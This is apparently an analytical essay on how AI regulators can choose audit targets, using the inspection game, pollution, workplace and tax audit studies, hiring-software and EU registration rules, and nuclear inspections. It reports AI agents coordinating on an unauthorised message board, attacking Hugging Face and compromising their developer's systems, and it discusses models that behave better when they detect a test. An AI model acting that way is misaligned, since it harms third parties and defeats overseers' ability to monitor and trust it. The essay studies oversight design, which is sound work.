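No outcome is stable if the regulator and the developers each always make the same choice. If every developer complies, audits cost money and find nothing, so the regulator stops auditing. Breaches then carry no risk, so developers start to commit them. That makes audits worthwhile again, and once the regulator audits everybody, developers no longer gain from breaches.

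The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the regulator audits some of the time and some developers breach. Each side's rate must leave the other side indifferent between its two options, because otherwise the other side would always choose the better one. Ishikawa and Fontanari assume that an audit always exposes a breach. With the detection rate d added, the two conditions are:

- The developer is indifferent when y × d × F = g, so the audit rate is y = g / (d × F).
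- The regulator is indifferent when x × d × r = k, so the breach rate is x = k / (d × r).

The audit rate is still 66.7%. Suppose an audit costs the regulator 200,000 euros and it values exposing a breach at 20 million euros, mostly for the harm this prevents. The breach rate is then 0.2/(0.2 × 20), or 5%.

Now suppose that lawmakers double the fine to 30 million. The audit rate falls to 33.3%, but the breach rate stays at 5%. The higher fine at first makes developers more careful, so audits find fewer breaches, and the regulator cuts them back until a breach is worth the risk again. The breach rate depends only on the cost of an audit, the value of a catch and the detection rate, so a regulator that wants fewer breaches in this game needs cheaper or better audits. Doubling the detection rate to 40% would halve both the breach rate, to 2.5%, and the number of audits needed.

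This result depends on the regulator being unable to commit to an audit rate in advance. If it could commit to auditing slightly more than a third of deployments after the fine doubled, it would deter every tempted developer. Its auditors would then find no breaches year after year, and people would question whether they were needed. The result would also change if the regulator kept the fines, because a higher fine would then make each breach it caught worth more to it. The result does not apply to a regulator that can do only ten audits a year. Its audit rate would be far below both 66.7% and 33.3%, so it would use all ten audits and tempted developers would still breach.

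Ishikawa and Fontanari question the result in another way. In their simulations, a limited number of citizens and inspectors copy peers who do better instead of calculating an equilibrium, and chance eventually leads everyone in each group to behave the same way. Crime is more likely to die out when fines are high or barely above the gain from crime than when they are moderate. But when inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the fine stops mattering, and a low initial crime rate can end with everyone committing crimes. These findings probably have little relevance to AI, where a single agency sets the audit policy and large developers have lawyers who read it.

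Some AI researchers have found the same equilibrium when one model checks another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained one model to solve programming problems and another to decide whether to flag its answers. Their analysis shows that heavier penalties discourage wrong answers but also weaken the checker's incentive to look for them. Adding an outer program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards reduced the solver's hallucinations by up to 52% on programming tests. For a regulator, the nearest equivalent would be a legislature that funds a fixed number of audits regardless of what they find.

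Illinois's yearly audits are a commitment of this kind, but only for the company as a whole. The threshold depends on the chance that an auditor examines a particular deployment, and the law does not specify that chance.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

The best-known experiment on random and discretionary inspections took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator had too few inspectors for its factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator on 960 plants and assigned half of them at random to extra inspections. The regulator usually chose which plants to visit, but the extra inspections had to be random.

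According to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each plant in the treatment group was certain of one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year. The average plant had received about 1.2 in the year before the experiment. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), the officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the treatment group, so any difference between the groups should come from the inspections. Some plants also took part in a separate experiment on who pays private auditors, and the researchers spread these plants evenly between the groups.

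The extra inspections more than doubled the total but barely improved compliance. Among plants that received no reminder letter, about 60% of pollution readings in the comparison group met the legal standard at the end of the study. The share was 2.5 percentage points higher in the treatment group, a difference that could be due to chance. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

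Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most, to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. They estimated that about half of the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while the plants that looked dirtiest might get ten. In the model, an inspection that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

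That threefold gap comes from a simulation and depends on the model's assumptions about how officials choose. The weak effect of the random inspections is an experimental result, but poor targeting may not be its only cause. The supplement shows that the regulator took no action at about 83% of the points where it could have acted against a plant, and that it was more likely to act when a reading was several times the limit. A moderate polluter could therefore expect most extra inspections to lead to nothing, much as a developer can if it recognises the audit. Where regulators penalise only the worst cases, inspectors who already know roughly where those are will do better than random selection.

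Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Even so, factories are easier to judge from outside than AI systems. An official can see a smoking chimney or hear complaints from neighbours, but may have no comparable signal about a hiring algorithm.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that selected workplaces by both risk and chance, which made it possible to measure the inspections' effects.

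Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could visit, and software chose that many at random. Employers did not learn they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced.

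*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared workplaces that the software had drawn with others on the same lists that it had not. The sample has 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers estimate that a serious injury costs about $53,500, so the reduction is worth nearly $130,000 per inspection.

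The researchers then asked whether OSHA could have chosen better. They trained statistical models on half of the random sample, using facts such as earlier injuries, industry, size, past inspections and how promptly the firm paid its bills, and tested them on the other half. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where the models predicted an inspection would help most. Visiting those with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The gain could have been up to 850 million dollars over the decade. A workplace's record from two years ago predicts its current hazards less well than one might expect, and some firms with bad records are also unlikely to change after a visit.

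No agency has yet shown these gains in practice, and employers might behave differently under a new rule. But the gains remained when the researchers trained the models only on lists up to 2006 and applied them to later ones. Johnson and colleagues measured only the effect of a visit on the workplace inspected. If the programme also made every employer on the lists more careful, that change would appear in both groups and cancel out. This deterrent effect may be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

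The Gujarat and OSHA results are compatible. Officials in Gujarat chose better than a lottery among all the plants in the study, and OSHA's simple rule of visiting the workplaces with the worst records did worse than a good prediction. Johnson and colleagues could make that prediction only because OSHA had picked some workplaces at random. Otherwise, they could not have separated the effect of an inspection from OSHA's reasons for choosing the workplace.

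### How US tax officials train a risk score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its random and targeted audits separate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), some of whom were IRS staff, describe the system in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

Under its National Research Program, the IRS draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random within income groups and checks them almost line by line. It uses the results to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay (about $441 billion in a recent estimate). It also uses them to train a score called the Discriminant Function, which rates how likely a return is to need a large correction. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an ordinary audit, whose purpose is to collect money. The IRS does not use the results of ordinary audits to train the score or to make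 this part of the tax gap estimate.

Targeted audits alone cannot show that a risk score ranks some AI systems too low. Suppose a regulator's score ranks hiring tools high and coding assistants low. The regulator audits hiring tools, finds some breaches and concludes that the score works. If coding assistants are worse, the regulator does not find out, because it never audits them. Retraining the score on these audits makes the problem worse, because they add evidence about hiring tools and none about coding assistants. A random sample includes some low-scoring systems, so the regulator can learn that it has ranked them wrongly.

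Random audits are unpopular, however. Henderson and colleagues note that the research sample has been shrinking and is under pressure to shrink further. This is the commitment problem from the inspection game. Random audits keep the score accurate but find less than other audits, so a budget office wants to cut them first.

### Designs that mix the two rules

A regulator can get most of the benefit of targeting and still learn about the whole population if every possible target has some chance of selection and the regulator knows that chance. It weights each finding by one divided by the probability of selecting that target. If it audits one deployment in 20 in some group, each breach it finds there counts as 20, because on average 19 similar breaches go unaudited for each one found. Statisticians call the weighted total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, meaning it is right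 on average over many samples.

Henderson and colleagues designed such a method for tax audits. It scores each return, sorts the returns into groups by score, picks a group with a probability that rises with its average score, and then draws a return at random from that group. The IRS can adjust how strongly the method favours high scores and set a minimum chance of selection for every group. To compare methods, they used returns from the random research sample for 2006 to 2014, whose audit results they already knew. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

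| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest scores only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed, with known probabilities | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The mixed method found more than three times as much as random selection and nearly as much as pure targeting, and the small gap with pure targeting may be due to chance. Its estimate was right on average but varied so much between runs that, in a single run, the biased estimate from the highest scores would typically have been closer to the truth. The mixed method's estimate has the advantage when a regulator averages over many years, because averaging shrinks errors due to chance but not a bias of 16%.

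In the standing example, suppose the regulator gives 20 of the 100 deployments a high score, and four of the five bad ones are among them. It could use six audits on the high-scoring group and four on the other 80, choosing at random within each group. Each high-scoring deployment then has a 30% chance of an audit, and each of the others has a 5% chance. The next table compares this with a plain lottery and with using all ten audits on the high-scoring group. Its last column shows what happens if all five bad deployments have low scores.

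| How the regulator spends ten audits | Chance of exposing at least one breach if the score is good | The same chance if all five bad deployments score low |
|---|---|---|
| By lot among all 100 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Six on the high scorers, four on the rest | 22.9% | 4.9% |
| All ten on the high scorers | 34.6% | 0% |

A regulator that relies more on its risk score gains more when the score is good and loses more when it is bad. The mixed design more than doubles the chance of success when the score is good, and still leaves some chance of success when it is not.

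It does not deter much, though. With a 30% chance of an audit and a 20% detection rate, a high-scoring developer faces an expected fine of 900,000 euros, less than half of what it would gain from a breach. The estimated number of deployments in breach would also be very rough, because a single breach found in the low-scoring group would add 20 to it.

The weights also don't correct for audits that miss a breach. If each audit of a bad deployment has a 20% chance of exposing it, the weighted estimate will be one bad deployment, on average, when there are five. The regulator could correct for this by multiplying by five, but only if it knew the detection rate. IRS auditors also miss some kinds of misreporting, possibly most often among the rich, so the agency adjusts its estimates statistically. Random selection therefore gives an unbiased estimate of what audits would find, but that estimate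 leaves out the breaches they would miss.

### When the company supplies the score's inputs

The main objection to risk scores is that much of the information behind them comes from the company. OSHA built its lists from injury reports that employers wrote. An AI regulator would probably rely on developers' test results, incident reports and descriptions of their own systems. A company that hides its problems well gets a low score, so the score may steer auditors away from the worst cases. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a researcher argues that this already happens in workplace safety. He writes that selecting by injury rate leads inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while they miss dangerous firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reporting.

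The problem is worse with scrutiny-dependent systems, because the company need not lie. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its developer can truthfully report excellent results. Meta's clean-up of its Ad Library would likewise have made the company look less risky in any score based on what officials found there. Past audits are also a poor input, because four out of five audits of a bad deployment in the standing example find nothing. A score trained on those results would rate such deployments as safe.

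Companies can also respond to the score itself. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer that knows how closely an auditor will follow up each kind of harm and divides its safety work accordingly. In one worked example with three kinds of harm, society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. The developer works equally on all three when the auditor watches them equally. If the auditor instead gives most of its attention to the first, the developer roughly doubles its work on that harm and cuts its work on the other two by more than 70%.

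Weighted by how much society cares about each harm, total harm in that example fell by about 5%, because the developer had moved its effort towards the most important problem. Burnat and Davidson show that such a shift can also increase total harm. A regulator that expects the response can use it, but one that neglects a serious harm because it is hard to measure will probably get more of that harm. They have not tested their mathematical model on real developers.

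OSHA took some steps to guard against bad data, which Johnson and colleagues describe in their online appendix. It checked a random sample of survey answers against employers' injury logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. It also put some workplaces on the target list for not answering the survey or for reporting very low injury rates. Reviews for OSHA found little misreporting, and a comparison with insurance claims from 2003 found differences but no systematic undercount.

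An AI regulator could copy both measures, for example by checking a sample of incident reports against the developer's records and by treating an unusually clean report as a reason to investigate. But the employers kept the logs too, so checking a report against the log catches only a company that recorded an injury and then left it out of the report. Researchers have found in other surveys that workers don't report some injuries to their employers and that employers don't record others, especially minor ones. A developer that didn't log its failures would also pass the check.

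A better defence is to use inputs that the company does not control. The OSHA models used some, such as the industry's average injury rate and whether a complaint had led to an earlier inspection. For AI, a regulator might use complaints from users, the number of people affected, or the seriousness of the decisions that a system makes. These inputs are better indicators of how much harm a breach would do than of whether there is one. The regulator could use them to identify the systems where a breach would matter most, then choose among those by lottery, which would leave the company less to manipulate.

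Some theorists assume that the auditor already has the information it needs about a system. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether an AI company has really removed someone's data from a model. It assumes that the auditor knows the model's relevant characteristics in advance, for instance from registers under the AI Act. Developers supply the information in these registers, so the assumption holds only if they fill them in honestly.

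### Whether random audits waste effort

Random audits are usually criticized for spending scarce time on companies that have done nothing wrong. In the tax simulation, 53% of random audits found almost nothing, and Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such audits can make honest taxpayers less compliant afterwards. In the standing example, an average of 9.5 of the ten audits in a plain lottery go to compliant deployments. An audit may take weeks of staff time at a hospital or a small company.

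Targeting reduces this waste less than one might expect. Even audits of the highest-scoring tax returns found almost nothing 36.5% of the time, although the score used 500 facts about each return and was updated with the results of earlier audits in the simulation. The mixed method was only about one percentage point worse. Choosing a modest share of audits at random therefore wastes only slightly more of them than pure targeting, and it lets the regulator notice when its score has gone wrong. Regulators can reduce the burden further by choosing at random only among deployments where a breach would be serious, as OSHA did within its lists.

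A lottery also protects the regulator from suspicion. Officials who choose freely can favour a company or punish a critic, and the J-PAL summary mentions this temptation as a reason for fixed rules. The risk is greater in AI, where a few large companies deal with the same officials year after year. If the regulator publishes the probabilities and the method of the draw, a company cannot easily claim it was singled out.

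Unlike the IRS, an AI regulator cannot yet learn a risk score from random audits, because it would find too few breaches. Ten random audits a year, at a detection rate of 20%, would expose a breach about once in ten years. For now, the score will mostly be expert judgement, as it was in Gujarat. Regulators could pool their results. If each of the 27 EU countries made four random audits a year by the same method, and the same share of deployments were in breach as in the standing example, the 108 audits would expose about one breach a year. If the systems could not recognise them, the audits would expose more than five.

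## Who draws up the list from which targets are picked

Pooling random audits across countries helps only with deployments that appear on a register. Random selection and risk scoring both need a list of systems to choose from, which statisticians call the *sampling frame*. A system missing from the list can't be selected. Regulators seldom compile this list themselves. They rely on companies to register a system, publish an audit of it or admit that a rule applies to it, so a company may escape audits by keeping quiet.

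### The standing example with five entries missing

Suppose the developers of the five scrutiny-dependent deployments never register them. The register now has 95 entries, all compliant, and the regulator draws ten by lot as before. Its chance of exposing a breach falls from 9.6% to zero. The regulator could audit all 95 registered deployments every year with a detection rate of 100% and still find no breach. With ten audits, the chance would be 6.0% if two of the five were missing and 2.1% if four were.

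The regulator also learns nothing about the missing systems from clean results. In the original example, ten clean audits raised the probability that there were no bad deployments from 50% to about 53%. If the regulator instead thinks it equally likely that there are no bad deployments or that there are five, all off the register, its estimate stays at 50% after any number of clean audits, because the results would be the same in both cases. Weighting the findings by each target's chance of selection cannot fix this, because a missing deployment has no chance of being selected.

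A developer in breach also has a reason to stay off the register. If it registers, it can expect to pay 300,000 euros a year in fines, which it avoids by not registering unless the regulator finds it some other way. Suppose that failing to register carries its own fine of 15 million euros. Leaving aside the fine for the breach itself, the regulator would have to find at least 2% of unregistered deployments each year to remove the incentive to hide. If auditors learned to work without being recognised, the expected fine for a registered developer in breach would rise to 1.5 million euros a year, and the regulator would have to find 10%. A regulator that improves its audits therefore also has to search harder for undeclared systems, because better audits make hiding more attractive.

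To check that a list is accurate, an auditor picks entries and examines each one. To check that it is complete, the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as delivery notes or bank payments, and see whether the items recorded there are also on the list. Financial auditors call this second check *tracing*. It works only if the person who compiled the list did not also choose the other evidence.

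### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

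A tool falls under the law only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, two employers using identical software can have different legal duties, depending on how much influence each gives it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging their decisions.

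For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

About 95% of the employers had no audit on their websites, but the study cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. The researchers call this ambiguity *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody knows how many the law covers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them.

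Employers that do publish are probably not typical. The audits report an *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties.

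For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every published audit they could find up to November 2024. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so they had to search for them, which took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap does not measure violations. Some employers and auditors also post each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which removes the old one from view.

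The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Audit Report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025, concluded that the department had no effective system for enforcing the law, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

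The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. These are only possible breaches, and one company may account for several, but the difference suggests that the department's review was superficial. Its staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

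Timko and Schmidt write that the department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. So the 17 possible breaches all concern employers that had already published audits. Employers that published nothing could be better or worse, and neither review provides evidence either way.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Most test calls had gone astray, so little evidence could have reached it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate proactively,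 but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

The department has grown since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 the city announced a settlement with the delivery company DoorDash that requires a system for workers to send trip details directly to the department. This will give the department a record of those trips that the company did not compile.

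Hiring software is harder to trace this way, because applicants rarely know what software rejected them. Vendors would be a better source. Most employers that use these tools lease them, so a vendor's list of New York customers would show which employers have the software, including those that published nothing. But the law puts duties only on employers, and *Null Compliance* notes that the city has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere. The city could still ask a random sample of employers for their software contracts, if its lawyers agree with the Comptroller about the city's powers.

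The city has the same difficulty with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesman responded that this year's annual report covered a record number of tools. That number does not show how many tools the agencies left out.

### Systems that developers exempt themselves in the EU

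The EU's AI Act also lets companies judge whether its strictest rules apply to them, but it makes them leave a record. Under Article 6, a developer may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, provided that the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is for systems that do one of four things:

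- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A tool that files job applications by department might qualify, but a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, never does.

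A developer that considers its system exempt must write down its reasons before selling it and give them to the authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement to save companies paperwork, but the agreement that the Council and the European Parliament reached on the Digital Omnibus in May 2026 kept it.

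The database entries give auditors a list of systems whose developers claim the exemption. An authority can draw a random sample from that list, read the written reasons and compare them with what the systems do. If a developer classified its system as not high-risk to get round the rules, the authority can fine it. Without the database, authorities could ask for the reasons only from developers they already knew about, which is roughly the position New York is in. Authorities will have to wait until December 2027, when the high-risk classification starts to apply.

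The database will still have gaps. A developer that thinks its product falls outside the listed uses altogether has nothing to register. A deployer may also use a product in a way its developer never declared. If an employer starts ranking job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, the Act can treat the employer as the developer of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow, but the employer may not realise this.

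### Testing OpenAI's transcripts against a second record

The same problem arises after an incident, when the audit targets are records and the developer decides which to hand over. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been coordinating on a message board that they were not supposed to have. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they did and found.

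OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded several matters that a regulator would probably want to know about, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. It also excluded two things OpenAI had said publicly, that its agents had used such message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July.

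The investigators worked mainly with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on their main message board, and with a set of transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much agent activity the search had missed.

On their second visit they tested the transcripts against the message board:

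1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
2. An AI model searched the transcripts for the point at which an agent had written each message.
3. The investigators counted the messages whose author they could find. If a message has no author in the set, a transcript is missing or incomplete.

Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of them to an author. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the share of agent activity in the set at roughly 30%. Fifteen messages were enough to reveal a large gap but too few for a precise figure. If three of 15 can be traced, the true share that can be traced is probably between 4% and 48%.

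Before this test, the investigators had proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. After the test, OpenAI collected more for the third visit. It ran a simpler search, which looked for transcripts that mentioned the message board, and supplied 1,196 of them. These partly overlapped with the first set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

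They then repeated the test with 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and found the exact action that had written 93 of them. They linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, mostly because part of the agent's transcript was missing, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

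A sample of 100 messages gives only rough estimates. One message was not placed, so at the usual 95% confidence level, agents outside the set could have written anywhere from almost none to about 5.4% of all messages. The sample alone therefore supports "about 95% or more", which is slightly weaker than the investigators' wording. Seven messages were not traced to an action, so the transcripts could be missing between 3% and 14% of the activity. The same rate in a sample of 1,000 would narrow that range to between about 5.5% and 9%. The investigators also had a separate estimate, based on how often agents' working environments had reset, which was consistent with their result.

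Small samples often miss rare things. An agent that wrote one in every thousand messages had only about a 10% chance of appearing among the 100 sampled messages, so the test would probably not have shown that its transcript was missing, however important its messages were.

OpenAI found the additional transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, and the investigators tested the set with messages from that same board. The test could show that the search had worked, but an agent that took part in the attack without using the board could be missing from both records, and a larger sample would not fix that. The investigators looked for signs of other channels and concluded that these carried a small minority of the relevant communication, but they looked mostly in the transcripts of agents that had used the board. OpenAI also supplied both records, although trimming one to match the other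 without leaving traces would have been hard.

The tracing was also imperfect. The investigators relied on AI models for most of the analysis and describe those models as often unreliable. OpenAI's recount found six authors where the investigators had found three, which shows that a search can miss matches. Missed matches make a set look less complete than it is, and false matches make it look more complete.

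Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September that, according to The New York Times, the company had dictated the terms of the audit and limited its data to a single week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked whether the investigators had received any data about these posts, and whether OpenAI had refused any of their requests.

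The investigators describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. It invited them back twice, let them question nine of its researchers in some depth, and gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

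I see no contradiction between the two accounts.

The agreed period covered 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so "a single week" is roughly right for the data. Within that week OpenAI cooperated well, and the set of transcripts became nearly complete because the investigators could test it and show what was missing. They had no way to test the choice of dates. A regulator with the power to demand records could choose the period itself, or add a few randomly chosen weeks from outside the company's proposed period.

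### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared material

For more than half a century, nuclear inspectors have worked from lists compiled by the countries they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country signs an agreement, reports all its nuclear material and facilities, and admits inspectors, who choose what to verify from that report.

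For about 20 years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked declared material at declared facilities. In Iraq, its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site, and the press had speculated for years about what else Iraq might be doing. In 1991 the agency uncovered a secret weapons programme.

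The agency already had the legal authority to look beyond a country's list. Its standard agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and the drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a country reported. But inspectors had looked only at what was on the list, much as New York's department looked only at published audits. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's member states confirmed that it must verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct.

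Inspectors now check whether a country's declaration is complete by comparing it with their own findings and looking at the country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of facility by facility. For example, a country that mines far more uranium than its declared plants can use would need to explain the difference. If the country's information is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection of places that routine inspections don't cover.

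In an early case, the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings did not match North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material. In February 1993 the agency's board called for more information and access to two additional sites, which North Korea refused. In April the board found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, and it reported the country to the United Nations Security Council. The refusal was enough for the board to act, without proof of what was at the two sites. A similar rule would help an AI regulator. A developer that blocked a reasonable check that its list of systems is complete would face consequences even if nobody could show what was missing.

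In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which countries can sign to give inspectors routine access to more information and places. Inspectors used this *complementary access* to visit three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to the agency's head. The particles were useful because Iran had not selected them as evidence.

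The IAEA's conclusions also depend on what it was able to check. Of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. Some countries with very little nuclear material still have an older arrangement that excuses them from filing an initial report, and the IAEA warns that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about them.

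Regulators of AI could word their findings with the same care. New York's department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The public would have learned much more if the department had said that it found one problem in 32 published audits and had not looked for employers that failed to publish a required audit.

AI systems leave commercial records, such as developers' payments for computing power, vendors' invoices and contracts published by public bodies. A regulator could draw a random sample of these records and check whether the systems they relate to are on its register. It would have to get the records from cloud companies, vendors and public buyers, since a developer that left a system off the register could leave out the invoices as well.

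## Choosing targets from what developers report

Invoices and contracts can show that a system exists, but not whether it behaves worse with customers than with auditors. If anyone knows that, the developer does, so the regulator could ask. Suppose the regulator in the standing example requires every developer to state whether its system behaves differently in tests than in live use. The developers of the 95 compliant deployments truthfully file "no difference". If admitting a difference leads to a repair order, the developers of the other five also file "no difference", and all 100 forms are identical.

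Regulators can use developers' reports to choose audit targets only if a false report leaves the developer worse off than a true one. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for loans and taxes, and several papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI.

### Checking the reports that favour the reporter

In models of *costly verification*, one party can check another's report but has to pay for the check. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) cites Robert Townsend's 1979 work on lending as an early case, in which a lender cannot see how much a borrower's business has earned. The borrower may be tempted to understate its earnings to pay less, but has no reason to overstate them. So the lender checks only borrowers who report a bad year, and leaves alone those who pay in full.

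*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) derives efficient audit schemes for a tax authority that knows how wealth is spread across the population but not how much any one person has. In these schemes, people who report more wealth pay more tax and are less likely to be audited, and those who report the most are never audited. An audit never leaves an honest person worse off. The authority charges more in advance and often returns some of it when an audit confirms the report, but a liar who is audited doesn't get that money back.

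Developers benefit from reporting "no difference" to an AI regulator. Because no developer gains by falsely admitting a difference, the regulator can take admissions at face value and audit the developers that report "no difference". A risk score that treats "no difference" as a sign of safety would direct audits away from those developers. OSHA came closer to the economists' rule when it put some workplaces on its target list because they reported very low injury rates.

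Border and Sobel assume that audits never make mistakes and that the authority can commit to carrying them out. Like the regulator in the inspection game, the authority is tempted to stop auditing, because if the scheme works, everyone tells the truth and audits lead only to rebates.

The assumption of perfect audits matters even more here. If four of the five developers in breach told the truth, the regulator would have 96 clean forms and could audit just over 10% of them. If an audit detects 20% of breaches, the fifth developer would expect to pay about 0.3 million euros for lying, but admitting the breach and repairing the system would lose it a gain of 2 million. It would therefore lie, and the other four would do the same because they face the same choice.

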